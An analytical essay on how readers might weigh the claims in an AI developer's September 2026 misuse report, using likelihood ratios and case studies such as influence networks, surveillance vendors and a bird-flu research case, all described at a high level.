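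The September 2026 report shows why claims about prevented harm rank so low. In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines disruption as banning every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". But in one case, a group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had already built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude. The group may therefore still have a rocket programme despite losing its accounts.

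Another case shows how hard it is to credit a developer with stopping something that might have failed anyway. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic writes that it stopped the network early, before the network could build a real audience. But the sites were already publishing near-identical articles on 11 September 2025, and the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network seems to have run for at least eleven weeks. Anthropic also observes that influence operations often fail to reach real people, so the ban may have prevented very little.

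### Why admissions count for more

An admission that hurts the developer can be stronger evidence than a confident boast, even though developers make few of them. Suppose a developer would boast that a ban worked 90 percent of the time when it did and 45 percent of the time when it didn't. The boast has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose it would admit a failed ban in only 20 percent of the cases where the ban failed, but in one in 1,000 of the cases where it worked. The admission has a ratio of 200. (All four figures are invented.)

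Anthropic made several admissions of this kind in September. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic acknowledged that banning the account had no effect on the system, which runs on local computers with other models. It also acknowledged that the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude returned within days of being banned. Readers can believe both admissions with little further evidence.

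A company that admits to a failed ban is probably more honest than one that never does, but the admission is mainly evidence about that ban and only a weak reason to accept the company's figures on something else. Some apparent admissions also don't hurt a developer's reputation. A developer that says it faced exceptionally skilled attackers, for example, makes itself look more capable for having caught them.

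Outside corroboration adds less when the sources aren't independent. If two investigators each supply evidence with a ratio of 5, the combined ratio is 25 only if they worked independently. If one is repeating what the other told it, the ratio is still 5. Many cases fall in between. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign on Claude after OpenAI warned it about a user who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Anthropic knew what to look for from OpenAI's tip, so the two findings aren't fully independent. But Anthropic searched its own records and could have found nothing.

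### Which way to correct

A developer can exaggerate or understate how dangerous the attackers were, how much its model helped them, or how well it stopped them, so being sceptical of its report doesn't always mean assuming that things are less serious than the developer suggests.

A developer's account can overstate a threat when it relies on the attackers' own claims. An Istanbul company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia and marketed it as "military-grade". The platform's dashboard showed millions of views for one politician's account. Anthropic cautioned that it couldn't verify these figures, which came from the company's own tools. People who sell influence have a strong incentive to overstate it, and the developer sees what they type, so it is sensible to adjust such figures downwards.

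A developer may overstate or understate how much its model contributed. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all the work in a series of thefts that took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. That might leave out a good deal of human preparation, as critics thought the 80 to 90 percent figure did in 2025. In another case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic describes the model's help as "primarily clerical assistance", but it included study design, which most scientists wouldn't call clerical.

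Both descriptions may be fair, since the bird flu researcher was using much weaker models. But a developer gains from having a model that works like a team of engineers, not from one that helps people alter dangerous viruses, so I expect any bias to overstate the engineering help and understate the help with viruses.

Readers should nearly always assume there was more misuse than the developer reports, because the developer counted only what it noticed. So a reader of the September report might reasonably conclude that there are far more attackers than Anthropic describes, and that the typical one is less impressive than those in the report.

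### Two shortcuts that don't work

Cutting every claim by a fixed amount, such as half, doesn't work. If a developer reports ten operations, the real number is at least ten, so halving the count makes it less accurate. Halving the estimate of Claude's help with bird flu would probably also move it in the wrong direction. A claim that a particular company was responsible can't be halved at all. Even in drug trials, where the bias usually runs in one direction, selective reporting inflated some drugs' results far more than others.

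A claim that outsiders can't check doesn't become less likely because a developer made it. That would require a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that the developer was more likely to make the claim if it was false than if it was true. Readers who take the other shortcut and ignore all such claims overlook this. After the September report came out, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained about "more stuff that cannot be verified" and about news media repeating it without asking questions. The complaint about the media is often fair.

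A ratio near 1 leaves readers' beliefs unchanged, and few readers start out believing that criminals never misuse AI. Criminals use email, spreadsheets and cloud storage, so it would be very strange if none of them used AI. Outsiders have also confirmed parts of some cases, including the attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, so a reader who had dismissed all of Anthropic's claims would have been wrong about those parts.

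How much certainty a reader needs depends on what they plan to do. Suppose a hospital would need one day to search its logs for an attack that a developer has described, and would lose 500 days of work to an undetected break-in. If the search would catch the break-in in time to prevent that loss, it's worth doing as long as the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 500. A legislator who wants to ban a type of model based on the same report should ask for much more certainty.

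### Reading one case sentence by sentence

The September report includes a short case about a surveillance company, which Anthropic summarises in six sentences.

Anthropic first states that in June 2026 it banned an account that had used Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. This claim deserves high weight because it reports an event, and Anthropic could see both the conversations and the ban. Calling the platform "commercial" is partly an inference, but a modest one.

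It then attributes the work to "S2T Unlocking Cyberspace", apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting on its behalf. A named company can deny the claim or sue, which is a reason to think Anthropic checked. But the case study doesn't explain what connects the account to S2T, and "on behalf of" could cover a contractor whom S2T hardly knew. The attribution seems to deserve medium weight, perhaps at the lower end.

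According to the third sentence, the platform mapped users' locations, sorted people into coded groups and produced Arabic briefings in the style of a government report. Anthropic saw people asking for this, so the sentence deserves high weight as a description of the software. It's weaker evidence that a government was reading the briefings, because a vendor preparing a sales demonstration would want the same style.

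Anthropic writes that its findings "independently corroborate" a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists who had found an S2T brochure in files leaked from the Colombian military. The brochure is good outside evidence that S2T sold surveillance tools, but it doesn't show that S2T used Claude three years later.

The fifth sentence adds that the capabilities in the brochure closely match what Anthropic observed. The more unusual those capabilities are, the stronger this evidence is. If there were a 90 percent chance of a close match with S2T behind the account, and a 45 percent chance with a rival vendor, the match would only double the odds of S2T over the rival. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether its investigators suspected S2T before they compared the account with the brochure. If the resemblance led them to S2T, it would be a mistake to count it again as confirmation.

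Readers should most discount the last sentence, in which Anthropic writes that it found the activity at the pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of S2T's process against real targets. According to Forbidden Stories, those stages include getting fake accounts into private chat groups, phishing and breaking into people's devices. Most of that would happen outside Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges further down that it couldn't confirm whether it had happened, so "pilot stage" may describe only the part Anthropic could see. If there was an 80 percent chance of seeing nothing even if S2T had already gone after real people, then seeing nothing was at most 1.25 times as likely if it hadn't.

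In the key findings below the summary, Anthropic reports more than 255 "synthetic" social media accounts and takes them as a sign that the operator was stockpiling fake accounts for later use. But in a note at the end of the case, Anthropic describes the handles as part of a "synthetic training corpus". Developers often make up examples to train software that sorts people into categories, and such examples would need to include both supporters and opponents of the Iranian government, as these did. Anthropic also says in the note that it doesn't think anyone had used the handles in a real operation, which is consistent with either explanation. So the evidence fits a stock of fake accounts and a set of invented training data about equally well.

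Anthropic doesn't mention whether the operator came back after the ban, but it may not know, so that omission means little. It also doesn't mention when the account was opened or what led investigators to it, though it certainly knows both. It gave the opening dates for a group of Russian drone engineers in the same report, so it has no general rule against publishing them. It may have had a good reason to leave the date out here, or nobody may have thought to include it. But until Anthropic gives the date, a reader has some reason to suspect that the account was open for longer than "pilot stage" suggests.
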